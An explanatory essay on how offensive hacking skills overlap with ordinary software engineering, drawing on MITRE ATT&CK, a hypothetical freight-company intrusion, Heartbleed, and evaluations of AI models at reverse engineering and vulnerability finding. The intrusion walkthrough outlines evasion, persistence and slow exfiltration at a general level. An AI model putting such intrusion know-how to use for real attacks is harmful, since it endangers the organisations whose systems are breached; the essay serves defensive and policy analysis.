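# Shared and offense-specific skills in software engineering and hacking

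## The parts of offensive cyber work and how to test whether a skill is shared

Offensive cyber work means getting past a computer system's defenses to reach what its owner meant to keep closed, and often staying inside for a while. Criminals do it for money, and states do it to spy or to sabotage. Companies also hire red teams to attack them as a real adversary would, so that they can learn where their defenses fail. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes researchers at MITRE, a US nonprofit that does technical research for the government, as saying that such operations have often needed highly educated operators, "multidisciplinary teams" and a well-funded sponsor.

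Some of the skills on an offensive cyber team are ordinary software engineering, like reading unfamiliar code or working out why a program crashed. Others, like hiding from a security team, have little use outside an attack. Companies that build AI models now have a commercial reason to distinguish the two, because the models they sell to programmers can also attack computers.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone break the system's security rules. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability*, and several cover weak procedures as well as weak code. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should forbid. A mitigation is a built-in defense that makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them.

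Mitigations are easy to confuse with patches. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defense company Lockheed Martin, includes both in a table of defensive measures. A patch prevents exploitation altogether by removing the flaw. Data execution prevention, a mitigation that stops a processor from running instructions stored in memory meant for data, only disrupts an exploit that has already started. The flaw is still there, and a better attacker may find a way around the defense.

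### One intrusion from start to finish

A hypothetical freight company has 400 employees and a web portal where customers upload shipping documents. An intruder wants to steal its contract prices and sell them to a competitor.

The intruder first chooses the company. Job adverts mention which portal product it uses, staff profiles show that two people run its IT department, and the trade press suggests that the prices are worth something. Any sales analyst could do this research, but weighing the reward against the risk is more specific to crime and espionage.

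Next, the intruder needs to find a flaw. The portal's maker offers a trial copy, so the intruder has time to read the code. The part that opens uploaded documents reads each document's length from a number inside the document and never checks that number. The program relies on the stated length matching the real length. Programmers call a condition that a program relies on at a given point an invariant. Finding this flaw takes skill at reading code and noticing cases its author didn't consider. A reviewer at the portal's maker would need the same skill to catch the mistake before release.

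Turning a known flaw into a working attack takes further work. The first malformed document only crashes the trial copy. The intruder then spends days debugging, gaining limited kinds of control over the program's memory and combining them until one document makes the portal run the intruder's own instructions, which is called code execution. This step requires low-level debugging and also a knowledge of mitigations and their gaps that most application programmers never acquire.

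The intruder now controls the real portal, but the prices aren't stored there. A maintenance script on the portal contains an administrator's password, which also works on the file server. Moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. The skill is system administration, practiced without documentation of the network.

The two IT staff might notice the intruder at any point, so the intruder avoids detection (evasion) by working in office hours and sticking to administration tools that the company already uses. The intruder also adds a scheduled job that reopens the connection after a restart. This is an example of persistence, which means keeping access through restarts, password changes or a partial clean-up. Every junior administrator can write a scheduled job, but knowing which one a defender will overlook is a separate skill.

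Finally, the intruder finds the contracts database, exports the prices and sends them out in small pieces over a week. The export is routine data work, but sending the data slowly is part of hiding the intrusion.

### How the standard models divide an attack

Security staff already have ways of cutting an intrusion into stages, and two of them dominate. The older is Lockheed Martin's kill chain, which Hutchins and colleagues adapted from US military targeting doctrine. It has seven phases:

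1. Reconnaissance: researching and selecting targets.
2. Weaponization: joining an exploit to a remote-access program in one deliverable file.
3. Delivery: getting that file to the target, most often by email, website or USB stick in the attacks that the company saw from 2004 to 2010.
4. Exploitation: triggering the intruder's code.
5. Installation: planting a back door.
6. Command and control: opening a channel from the compromised machine back to the intruder.
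7. Actions on objectives: taking or damaging data, or moving on to other machines.

The process is called a "chain" because a failure at any one phase interrupts all of it. A defender therefore needs to block only one phase, provided the intruder cannot work around the block.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of what real attackers have done, is finer-grained. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe its design in *MITRE ATT&CK*. Tactics are the attacker's short-term goals, techniques are ways of reaching those goals, and sub-techniques are more specific versions of techniques. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The current version, version 20, came out on October 13, 2026. Its part on company networks and cloud systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Many older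 texts give 14 tactics because they predate version 19, released in April. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that version, it split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which is concealment, and Defense Impairment, which is breaking the defenders' tools.

Set against both models, and using the tactic names that MITRE now lists, the freight intrusion divides roughly like this:

| Step | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactics |
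|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Find a flaw | No phase of its own | Resource Development |
| Exploit it | Weaponization, Delivery, Exploitation | Initial Access, Execution |
| Move through the network | Actions on Objectives | Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement |
| Stay hidden and keep access | Installation, Command and Control | Stealth, Defense Impairment, Persistence, Command and Control |
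| Take data | Actions on Objectives | Collection, Exfiltration |

The remaining tactic, Impact, covers destroying or disrupting systems and data, which this intruder has no wish to do.

The kill chain and ATT&CK hardly cover finding the flaw, which is perhaps the most intellectually demanding part of an attack. The kill chain's weaponization phase starts with an exploit that somebody already has. ATT&CK has only a general tactic for acquiring resources, and Strom and colleagues state that it is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software. Both models were developed for network defenders, who see what an intruder does on their machines but not the weeks someone spent looking for the flaw in a trial copy of the software.

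That is why neither model can serve as a list of skills. Both list actions, and you can't tell from an action what ability is behind it. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a small Windows program that displays a computer's network settings. Support staff run it to fix a bad connection. Intruders run the same command to learn where they are, so it falls under an ATT&CK technique. The label for deleting a file also depends on the goal. It counts as hiding when the purpose is to remove traces and as Impact when the purpose is destruction, though either may take almost no skill.

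Workforce planners distinguish tasks from skills. NIST's *NICE Framework Glossary of Terms*, part of a US government scheme for describing cybersecurity jobs, defines a task as an activity directed toward an organization's objectives and a skill as "the capacity to perform an observable action". A task can require several skills, each of which may also be used in dozens of other tasks. For instance, exploiting the portal's flaw required low-level debugging and knowledge of mitigations.

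The stage models therefore need a skill breakdown added to them, and Google DeepMind has tried to build one. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) draws seven typical attack patterns from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and looks for the stages that demand the most resources from attackers. It then sorts 50 private test challenges into four groups of bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the now long-outdated model tested, solved only 11 of the 50, but the differences between groups are still informative. It scored 40% on operational security (avoiding discovery and blame), 30% on malware development, 11% on information gathering and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

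Those figures may not be a reliable ranking of four pure skills, because a model can fail an "exploitation" challenge by being careless at the command line, even if it is good at exploitation. Common failures across the test included wrong command options and invented parameters, which are ordinary programming mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the operational security challenges were easier because they needed fewer long runs of perfect syntax. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, argues in *CyScenarioBench* that tests of narrow skills need to be supplemented by tests of whole operations, in which each decision depends on earlier ones.

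### Three tests for a shared skill

A shared skill is one that people also need and develop in ordinary software engineering, while an offense-specific skill is one they use mainly to attack systems. Three tests help distinguish the two.

Under the operation test, a skill is shared if the attacker and the engineer do the same mental work, whatever their purposes. The test compares what information each starts with, what each must keep track of, and what would count as a right answer. The portal's reviewer and the intruder both ask what happens when the stated length is wrong, and the same fact about the program answers it, so finding that flaw is a shared skill by this test.

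Under the demand test, a skill is shared if legitimate employers want it. The test is useful only if it is limited to employers whose business is making or running software, because red teams will pay for nearly anything an attacker can do.

The same US job scheme provides some rough evidence. In March 2025, NIST dropped 12 military and intelligence roles from its general framework, according to its *NICE Framework Components v2.0.0* (2025). One of them was a role whose holder works to "penetrate targeted networks". The 12 roles carried 789 statements of tasks, knowledge and skills. NIST withdrew 275 of these statements and kept the other 514, about 65%, either because they also belonged to remaining parts of the framework or because reviewers thought they could be useful elsewhere. NIST's *Change Logs* show no return of the dropped roles up to the April 2026 version.

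That suggests a good deal of overlap, but the figure is weak evidence. NIST's stated reason for removing the roles was that they fall under military and intelligence law, not a lack of civilian demand. Several of the 12 roles are for planners, analysts and linguists, who may never work with an exploit. NIST also does not report how many statements it kept because another role uses them and how many it kept on the reviewers' hunch.

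The transfer test measures whether practice at one job improves performance at the other. It is the hardest test to run on people because they aren't randomly assigned to careers. A good programmer who becomes a good hacker may have had the talent for both all along. Transfer can also run mostly in one direction. Years of debugging may help a person write exploits far more than years of writing exploits help them design a payroll system.

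The tests can disagree, as they do about avoiding detection in the freight intrusion. Before each move, the intruder asks what the company's monitoring will record and whether anyone will look at it. An engineer who looks after alerts asks nearly the same thing about a nightly backup, namely which log entries it will produce and whether they will wake somebody up. The skill is therefore shared under the operation test. Under the demand test it splits in two, because software companies pay to make alerts more accurate and only red teams pay to slip past them. As for transfer, the engineer surely learns what normal noise looks like, but whether that makes anyone good at hiding in it is an open question.

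When the tests conflict, which one should count depends on the decision. The transfer test matters most for an AI developer, because if engineering practice alone produces an ability to attack, leaving attacks out of the training will not keep that ability out of the model. The demand test estimates how many honest customers would miss the skill. The operation test is the easiest to apply, since it takes only careful thought about the two jobs, and its result is best treated as a prediction of what a transfer experiment would find.

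### How models acquire skills, and why it matters

Transfer experiments are at least feasible with AI models, because a developer can train two copies that differ in one respect. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and it gains its skills in two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code, and adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Predicting code well requires some grasp of what code does. The developer doesn't choose the resulting skills one at a time, and the collection will normally include security textbooks and public notices of old vulnerabilities unless somebody filters them out. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring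 behavior more likely. *Hacking with AI*, a report from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes the same sequence of learning from unstructured data followed by reinforcement from human feedback. A typical coding task is to repair a bug until the software's tests pass. This rewards reading code, tracing a fault to its cause and trying again after a failure, all of which the freight intruder needed to do.

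Some direct evidence suggests that general ability carries over. Anthropic reports work with Carnegie Mellon University in which models with no special training in cybersecurity completed multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines. But a toolkit called Incalmo turned the models' plans into exact commands, so part of the skill lay in the toolkit. More recently, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans for the research organization RAND in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive capability much more widely available, even to people without expertise. An earlier RAND study of people working with AI assistance found no statistically significant benefit.

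The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, reports that its members' safety policies have converged on two dangers: a model that gives substantial help to unskilled attackers, and a model that carries out a whole attack alone. It also acknowledges that the ability to identify a vulnerability helps both the defender who patches it and the attacker who exploits it. DFRLab saw the same overlap in models' output, where a script useful for hacking closely resembles one useful for harmless work.

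Whether a developer can sell strong coding ability without also selling the ability to break into systems depends on which skills attacks require. If attack is engineering with a different purpose, the developer can supply both abilities or neither, and safety depends on controlling who uses the model and for what. If attacks also require a few offense-specific skills, a model that lacks one of them could fail at one stage of the kill chain and spoil the whole operation. But the missing skill wouldn't stop a human attacker who already has it or who has a ready-made tool that substitutes for it.

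### Separability as a ratio

The three tests sort skills by their nature. A developer also needs to know what happens on an attempt to take one away. A skill is separable if performance on it can fall a long way with little loss on ordinary engineering tasks. A simple ratio expresses this:

separability = relative loss on the offensive task ÷ relative loss on coding tasks

Here "relative loss" is the drop in the score divided by the score before the change.

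Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes 50% of a set of evasion challenges and 80% of a set of coding tasks. After a change to its training, it passes 10% of the evasion challenges and 78% of the coding tasks. It has lost 80% of its evasion score and 2.5% of its coding score. The ratio of these losses is 80 ÷ 2.5, or 32, so evasion looks highly separable from coding. Now suppose that a similar attempt to remove flaw-finding cuts that score from 60% to 30% and the coding score from 80% to 48%. The losses are 50% and 40%, and the ratio is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means that the two abilities decline together, and a developer could not sell the resulting model.

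The ratio is crude and can mislead. When the coding loss is small, measurement error can change the ratio greatly. If the coding score of 78% could as easily have been 77% or 79%, the ratio of 32 could have been anything from about 21 to 64. A result can also have a high ratio and still be useless. A model that loses 5% of its evasion score and 0.1% of its coding score has a ratio of 50 but remains nearly as good at evasion as before, so the ratio needs to appear with both losses. Finally, the ratio depends on both the skill and the method used to lower it, so a clumsy method can make a separable skill look inseparable.

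The choice of coding tasks matters at least as much. Low-level debugging is a small part of what most programmers do, but the people who write operating systems and browsers depend on it. If the coding test covers only web pages and business software, a model could lose that ability entirely and still score almost as well as before.

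## Reading, tracing and debugging code

Debugging often starts with a crash report. Suppose a customer of the freight company uploads a scanned invoice and the portal crashes. An engineer at the portal's maker receives a report with the version number, the memory address the program was trying to write to, and a list of the functions running at the time.

She first reproduces the crash by installing the same version on her own machine, getting the invoice from the customer and uploading it. Until she can cause the crash at will, she can't tell whether a later change has fixed it.

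The invoice is large and most of it is irrelevant, so she shrinks it. She removes the images, then the pages, then the text, and checks after each cut that the portal still crashes. Only a header of a few dozen bytes is left.

Next she traces the data back from the crash. The portal crashed because it copied more bytes of the document into an area of memory than the area could hold. A function that reads headers had taken the number of bytes to copy from four bytes near the start of the file, where the customer's scanner had written the wrong length.

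By this point she knows what each part of the code relies on. The copying function doesn't check the length because whoever wrote it assumed that any length passed to it would be right. Whoever wrote the header function assumed that the copying function would do the checking. Each assumption was reasonable alone, but together they left the length unchecked. She could add a check where the crash happened, but the false length might still do damage elsewhere in the portal, so she looks for a fix in the header function, where the cause is.

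### The same crash in an attacker's hands

An intruder with a trial copy of the portal could produce this crash with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. The intruder would then reproduce the crash, shrink the file, trace the length back to the header and find the missing check, just as the portal maker's engineer did.

The engineer's and the intruder's work differs once they know the cause. The engineer changes the code to reject documents whose stated length is wrong, keeps the tiny file as a permanent test and closes the report. She can do this without learning what the fault would have allowed. The intruder leaves the fault alone and tries to find out how far past the end of the memory area a document can write, what the portal keeps there, and whether the document can determine the new values.

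Defenders sometimes need to ask these questions too. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues report in *The Industrial Age of Hacking* that fuzzing one application produced thousands of crashes, and a team with that many has to pick out the dangerous ones. Outside hackers who report flaws to companies have a different reason. Votipka (2020) found in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* that they stress the need for a working demonstration, which saves them long arguments with the developers. But an engineer who can fix a fault in ten minutes has little reason to spend a week finding out how serious it was.

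### Studies of testers and hackers

Votipka's interviews are good evidence of how similar the two kinds of work are. In April and May 2017, he and his colleagues at the University of Maryland recruited 10 software testers, who check their own company's products, and 15 white-hat hackers, who look for flaws in other people's software so they can report them. In interviews of 40 to 75 minutes, each person broke their job down into goals and actions.

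Both groups described the same process. They first gathered background on the program. Then they learned how it worked, listed the inputs a user could influence and tried unusual ones, repeating these three steps until something looked wrong. Finally, they decided whether it was a security problem and reported it.

The groups also had similar knowledge of operating systems, programming languages and networks. They differed in the range of vulnerabilities they had seen. All 15 hackers read reports of flaws in a variety of programs, but only one tester did. Thirteen hackers and four testers had taken part in hacking exercises. This experience helped people recognize problems. One hacker spent a summer searching a complex program and found nothing. He then read reports about similar programs, returned to the first one and found a vulnerability in about a month.

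Votipka didn't measure performance, so the link between breadth of experience and success relies on self-reports. Hackers rated their own skill at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and testers rated theirs at 2.5. Yet three testers and only two hackers reported finding more than 500 vulnerabilities. Votipka cautions that these counts may depend on specialty, since people who work on websites find more but simpler flaws.

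The interviews also suggest that engineering experience helps with hacking. Eleven hackers and six testers said that working as a developer had taught them about the systems underneath a program. One hacker said he would never have thought of attacking a certain layer of a virtual machine if he hadn't written the core of an operating system for a university course.

*Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) reports similar accounts from 12 security professionals in central Europe with an average of nine years' experience. Some traced their intuition to earlier jobs as programmers. One, recalling years of writing C and C++, said, "I find the errors that I made back then." Participants thought that doing other IT work for two or three years before entering security was an advantage.

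However, reading code played a smaller part in their daily work. Clients rarely pay for a full source code review. Most of the effort in web application tests goes into checking whether one user can access another's data. Tests of internal company networks rely mainly on known flaws and bad configuration, and one participant said that nobody hunts for new flaws on such a job. Debugging skill is therefore very important for finding new vulnerabilities, but much less so for many of the intrusions that clients pay professionals to imitate.

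The experiment by Nosco and colleagues shows how much people with little hacking experience can do. In November 2019, 12 staff of the US military's Cyber Command spent a day on training, including a class on a popular fuzzer, and then two weeks looking for bugs in OpenWrt, open-source software for routers. Applicants had to know Linux, work with open-source projects, do research online, and read and modify programs in C. A junior programming job could have the same requirements. Eight of the 15 applicants had under a year of hacking experience.

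The participants formed two teams. Each team spent one week on two programs and the other week on a pool of about 1,000, with encouragement to give up quickly on hard ones. Much of the work was getting unfamiliar software to run and writing harnesses, small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code under test. In the weeks spent on two programs, the teams wrote 8 and 12 harnesses, which found between 2 and 4 distinct bugs in each 24-hour trial. In the weeks spent on the larger pool, they wrote 42 and 61, which found between 23 and 49.

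Nosco and colleagues set out to compare two strategies, so they had no comparison group of ordinary programmers. They also left scoring the severity of each bug to later researchers. Still, general programming skills and a day's training were evidently enough to find dozens of bugs, though judging those bugs may take more skill or training. In the example Nosco and colleagues use to explain their process, a mid-level hacker finds six inputs that crash a browser, can't exploit any of them and passes them to an expert.

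### Reverse engineering

The OpenWrt teams could look up the source code of everything they tested. Attackers often have only a compiled binary, which is a program in machine code, and must work out what it does without the source, a task called reverse engineering.

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor and drops most of what only a human reader needs, including comments, many of the names and much of the information about what kind of data each variable holds. Suppose the engineer's fix reads "if the stated length differs from the real length, reject the document". In the binary, that becomes one instruction that compares two numbers and another that jumps elsewhere depending on the result. Neither instruction shows that the numbers are lengths or that the jump leads to rejecting a document. A disassembler lists such instructions in readable form, and a decompiler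 reconstructs something like source code from them, with occasional mistakes. The analyst then has to recover the meaning. One of Votipka's participants found a call to a function labeled only "40F880", worked out that the function read a file, and renamed the function accordingly.

Many kinds of legitimate work require this skill. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) notes that malware, proprietary applications, legacy components and third-party programs often reach analysts only as binaries. Engineers also take apart old file formats and devices to make new products compatible with them. Happe and Cito found that people who test industrial control systems, such as those in power plants, commonly reverse engineer undocumented protocols, though they often have to stop for lack of time.

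Votipka observed 16 experienced reverse engineers to study how their work differs from ordinary code reading. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analyzed malware and one did both. In a session of about 70 minutes, each re-created an analysis, usually of a program they had recently reverse engineered.

They began with an overview of the program, which most got by listing the text it contained and the system functions it used. They then scanned promising parts for clues and ran small experiments to settle specific questions. One malware analyst saw a list of well-known websites followed by attempts to connect to each, and concluded that the program was checking for internet access. Another participant suspected that a program used the Blowfish cipher, so he ran it and a public version of Blowfish on a file of zeros to see whether the results matched.

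Earlier research found that programmers reading unfamiliar code also form guesses, look for telltale patterns and test their guesses by reading or running the program. But a programmer fixing a bug seldom needs the overview, because the error usually shows which part of the code to look at and colleagues can explain the rest. Reverse engineers also use clues that other programmers can ignore, such as the patterns particular compilers leave in their output. Comparing a program with a known implementation, as with Blowfish, appears to be unique to reverse engineers. Malware authors often deliberately make analysis harder by scrambling their stored programs, which the analyst must first unscramble.

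This evidence suggests that reverse engineering is largely program comprehension under worse conditions. It also suggests that the work is much the same for attack and defense, since malware analysts and vulnerability hunters followed the same process and differed mainly in which functions caught their attention. But Votipka compared his experts with published research rather than with programmers attempting the same tasks, so the study can't show how much a good programmer would struggle with a binary.

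### How AI models do at reverse engineering

AI models are now very fast at some of this work. According to Digital Today, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI put the time for a human expert at about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long. The human figure may be an estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and used experts' estimates for the rest.

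One task is weak evidence, but GPT-5.5 also did well on other long tasks. Six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. The model solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process. The suite also tests other skills, such as attacking websites, so it doesn't measure only reverse engineering.

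The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards such results as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The trends are consistent with that. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Data from the research nonprofit METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks. But developers may be training models for both abilities, in which case the two would improve together even if they had little in common.

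In October 2026, Doria and colleagues published a closer comparison of models with people. They gave nine models two small binaries that 48 people had already analyzed for *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of AI assistance in reverse engineering. Each model had five tries at each binary and, like the people, could inspect it but not run it. Each write-up could earn up to seven points for understanding. On both binaries, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were statistically no more than one point behind the best human group. The other six models were less consistent.

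The researchers also gave the models the same programs in more readable forms, including the original source code. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, improved substantially as a group. The leading commercial models showed no significant change, which suggests that compilation no longer makes programs much harder for them to understand, at least when the programs are small. This is uncertain because five runs per condition could miss a modest effect, and a model already near full marks has little room to improve. Giving the weaker models a whole decompiled program at once helped more than letting them look up source code piece by piece, so they were struggling to find the relevant code as well as to understand it.

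Large programs are harder to analyze. People in the study kept returning to the same functions, whereas the strong models fetched code from throughout the binary and rarely looked at it twice. To work this way, a model needs enough room for all the code it fetches. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real-world binaries and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group, would be too large even for a model that can take in a million tokens (fragments of text) at once.

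*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. To find where the models failed, it scored each run through eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the answer. On hard puzzles, the models recovered the program's structure but then got stuck trying to understand it, for instance when working out what conditions a valid input had to meet. Few of these runs succeeded with a larger budget or more reasoning. The models struggled more with comprehension, which programmers also need, than with using specialist tools. Some successes may owe more to memory than to comprehension, since models could give the answers to puzzles from one public collection after seeing only the descriptions.

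Models also change who can do this work. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, AI assistance raised novices' comprehension rate by about 98%, to the level of experts.

### Judging the skill by the three tests

Debugging is a shared skill under the operation test, up to the point of finding the cause of a crash. Reverse engineering is also shared, except for a few extra steps such as unscrambling malware.

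Debugging and reverse engineering differ on the demand test. Every software company pays for debugging, and a coding model that couldn't do it would be close to worthless. Reverse engineering has fewer buyers outside security, mainly companies that need compatibility with other people's products or depend on old software whose source code is lost. A developer that withheld reverse engineering would probably lose some customers but keep most, which is one reason to consider different rules for source code and binaries.

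The interviews suggest that software engineering gives people most of the skills they need to find vulnerabilities. The testers in Votipka's study knew the process and the systems but had seen fewer kinds of flaws than the hackers. People need years to see that many examples, while pretraining can expose a model to a large share of the public ones.

It is less clear whether skill with source code transfers to binaries. Doria and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did not transfer directly, and weaker models did better with more readable code, which fits that finding. The leading commercial models did well without the more readable code. But outsiders don't know how much compiled code or how many reverse-engineering tutorials their training data included, so their success doesn't show that practice with source code alone would have been enough.

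## Finding broken assumptions and edge cases

An engineer debugging a crash knows that something is wrong and looks for the cause. Someone hunting for new vulnerabilities usually starts with code that seems to work and looks for an assumption that some unusual input would make false.

In the freight portal, one such assumption, or invariant, was that a document's stated length matched its real length. A program has a bug when some input can make an invariant false. The bug is also a vulnerability when someone the system doesn't trust can use that input to break a security rule, such as "customers can't read each other's files". Suppose the portal made the same mistake when reading its configuration file, which only administrators can edit. The bug would be worth fixing, because a typo in that file might crash the portal, but an outsider couldn't exploit it.

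Many assumptions in code hold in all normal use, so bugs that appear only when they fail can survive for years. CGIF, a library for GIF images, relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. GIF compression stores repeated patterns in a table and replaces each one with a short code. The table has a fixed size, and when it fills up, the compressor adds a special code to clear it. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic describe how compressing an image that fills the table can produce data larger than the original and overrun the memory allocated for it.

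A harmless bug can become a vulnerability when the code is changed later. The video library FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice of a frame each block of pixels belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so their numbers never get that high. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice has the number 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganized the code.

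### Heartbleed

The most famous broken invariant of this kind was in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt connections. Two computers can check that their connection is still open by exchanging "heartbeats", in which one sends a short message and the other sends the same content back. Each message includes the length of its content.

From early 2012, OpenSSL's code used the length stated in a message without comparing it with what had arrived. Someone could send an empty message and state that it contained 64 kilobytes. The server would then copy 64 kilobytes of its memory, starting where the content should have been, and send them back. That memory could hold other people's data, and the server made no record of the exchange. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) mentions a breach at an American hospital company that began with this flaw and affected an estimated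 4.5 million patients.

OpenSSL's developers fixed the flaw in April 2014 with a few lines of code. The central line compares the stated length with the number of bytes received, and the server discards the message if the stated length is too large. The heartbeat specification already required this.

In *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture*, Bland (2014), a former Google programmer with an interest in testing, presents a short test he wrote that exposes the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. The test creates a message of 26 characters, states its length as 1,024, and checks that OpenSSL returns nothing. The repaired version passes, while the vulnerable versions return 1,024 characters, most of them from neighboring memory.

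Writing either the fix or the test depends on realizing that the stated length might be false. After that, either one can be written in an afternoon. The programmer who wrote the heartbeat code didn't think of it, and neither did the colleague who reviewed the change. Bland argues that people used to testing their own code would have checked the length out of habit. He may be right, but he wrote his test after the bug was public, so it doesn't show that the habit would have caught it.

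Wheeler explains why the usual tools missed Heartbleed. Most test suites check that correct input gives correct output, so they don't try a false length. Coverage tools report which lines of code the tests never run, so they can't reveal missing code. Fuzzers sent malformed input, but they were set up to detect crashes, and a program that reads too much memory usually keeps running. Fuzzing works well when a second tool stops the program at the first access outside its proper memory. Hanno Böck used this combination in 2015 to rediscover Heartbleed in six hours.

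Two groups had independently found the flaw in 2014 while doing ordinary engineering work. A Google team noticed it on March 21 while reviewing source code. Twelve days later, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it with a new feature of their commercial fuzzer. According to Synopsys (2017), which later sold that fuzzer, the engineers were developing tests for privacy leaks and failed certificate checks, and had picked OpenSSL to try them on.

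### Assuming a hostile user

Professional testers also think about edge cases, but they have good reason to rank them by how often they will happen. A video frame with 65,536 slices will practically never occur by chance, so a tester with a deadline should probably skip it. That ranking is useless against an attacker, who can deliberately create the rare file that breaks the program. The tester then has to ask whether the case is possible at all and who could cause it.

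Wysopal (2003), in *Learning Security QA from the Vulnerability Researchers*, gives an example of this difference. In 1997, Microsoft engineers took two independent researchers to dinner to learn how they kept finding flaws in Windows networking. One of them, known as Hobbit, had recorded the traffic between two Windows machines, repeated each action with slight changes, and compared the recordings until he knew what every field did. The Microsoft engineers had never considered this because they had the design documents. But those documents described how the protocol was supposed to work, and Hobbit had found actual behavior that its designers didn't know about.

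Wysopal therefore advises testers to look for things the program does that nobody intended, in addition to their usual search for functions that the design includes but the program lacks. This is called negative testing, and it means feeding the program input that no reasonable customer would enter, such as a username of 50,000 characters. Testers need some idea of what must never happen. For Heartbleed, the rule was in the specification. In business software, rules such as "one customer can't see another's invoices" may be so obvious that nobody has written them down.

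A tester must also judge whether outsiders can reach a bug. Wysopal notes that vulnerability researchers begin where an attacker can put data into the program, especially without logging in. More than 20 years later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues used much the same approach when they had an AI model rate each file in a project before searching it. The ratings ran from 1, for files that only defined constants, to 5, for files that handled logins or raw data from the internet. Engineers who plan a program's structure also follow data from one part to another, so judging reachability mostly means reading code from a particular starting point.

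Severity is harder to judge because it can depend on other bugs. The operating system OpenBSD checked the end of a range of numbers in certain network messages but not the start. The missing check was harmless on its own, but combined with a second mistake in the same code, it let an outsider crash any machine that accepted such messages. The combination went unnoticed for 27 years. A reviewer who spotted only the missing check could reasonably have decided that it didn't matter.

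### A new skill or a new question?

Wheeler believes that many developers find it very difficult to think like an attacker. Experiments with code reviewers suggest that many can find vulnerabilities but don't look for them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarizes an earlier study in which developers often missed a common and easily detected vulnerability in a code change. Many more found it after the researchers told them the change contained one.

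Reviewers don't get such a large hint at work. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) tested a smaller one in an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years' experience as professional developers. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

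One sentence of instruction can't teach a skill, so the reviewers who benefited must have had the ability already. The result may not extend to subtler flaws. To find the mistake in CGIF, reviewers would have to know how GIF compression works, and a reminder about security wouldn't give them that knowledge. But it is still engineering knowledge, and people who write image software are the most likely to have it.

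The checklist result fits less well with Votipka's interviews, in which hackers credited their success to having seen many kinds of flaws. Perhaps a list of flaws is a poor substitute for years of examples. The hackers may also have overrated their reading and succeeded mostly because of their habit of suspicion.

On this evidence, software engineers and hackers share the skill of finding broken invariants, and security work requires asking a new question more than learning a new ability. Judging a flaw's severity takes more specialized knowledge, because it depends on what attackers can do with the flaw and which mitigations hinder them.

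This makes discovery a poor choice of skill to withhold, because any user can ask the question. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues started their searches with a paragraph that essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability in the program. A developer could train a model to refuse that request, but the same user could ask for a list of inputs that the program handles wrongly. A model that couldn't answer would also be worse at writing safe code, because it would be prone to the mistake that the OpenSSL programmer made.

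### What AI models have found

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model a simulated computer with the source code, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but did not tell it how to use them to find flaws. They focused on memory errors, which are relatively easy to confirm, and human researchers validated the findings.

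The model's methods would be familiar to any maintainer. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, fuzzing and reading the code directly both failed. The model then went through past changes to the code, found one that fixed a security problem, and looked for other places that used the same function without the fix. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, it searched for functions that join pieces of text without checking whether the result will fit. One of them was in code that fuzzers had rarely reached because many conditions had to be true first.

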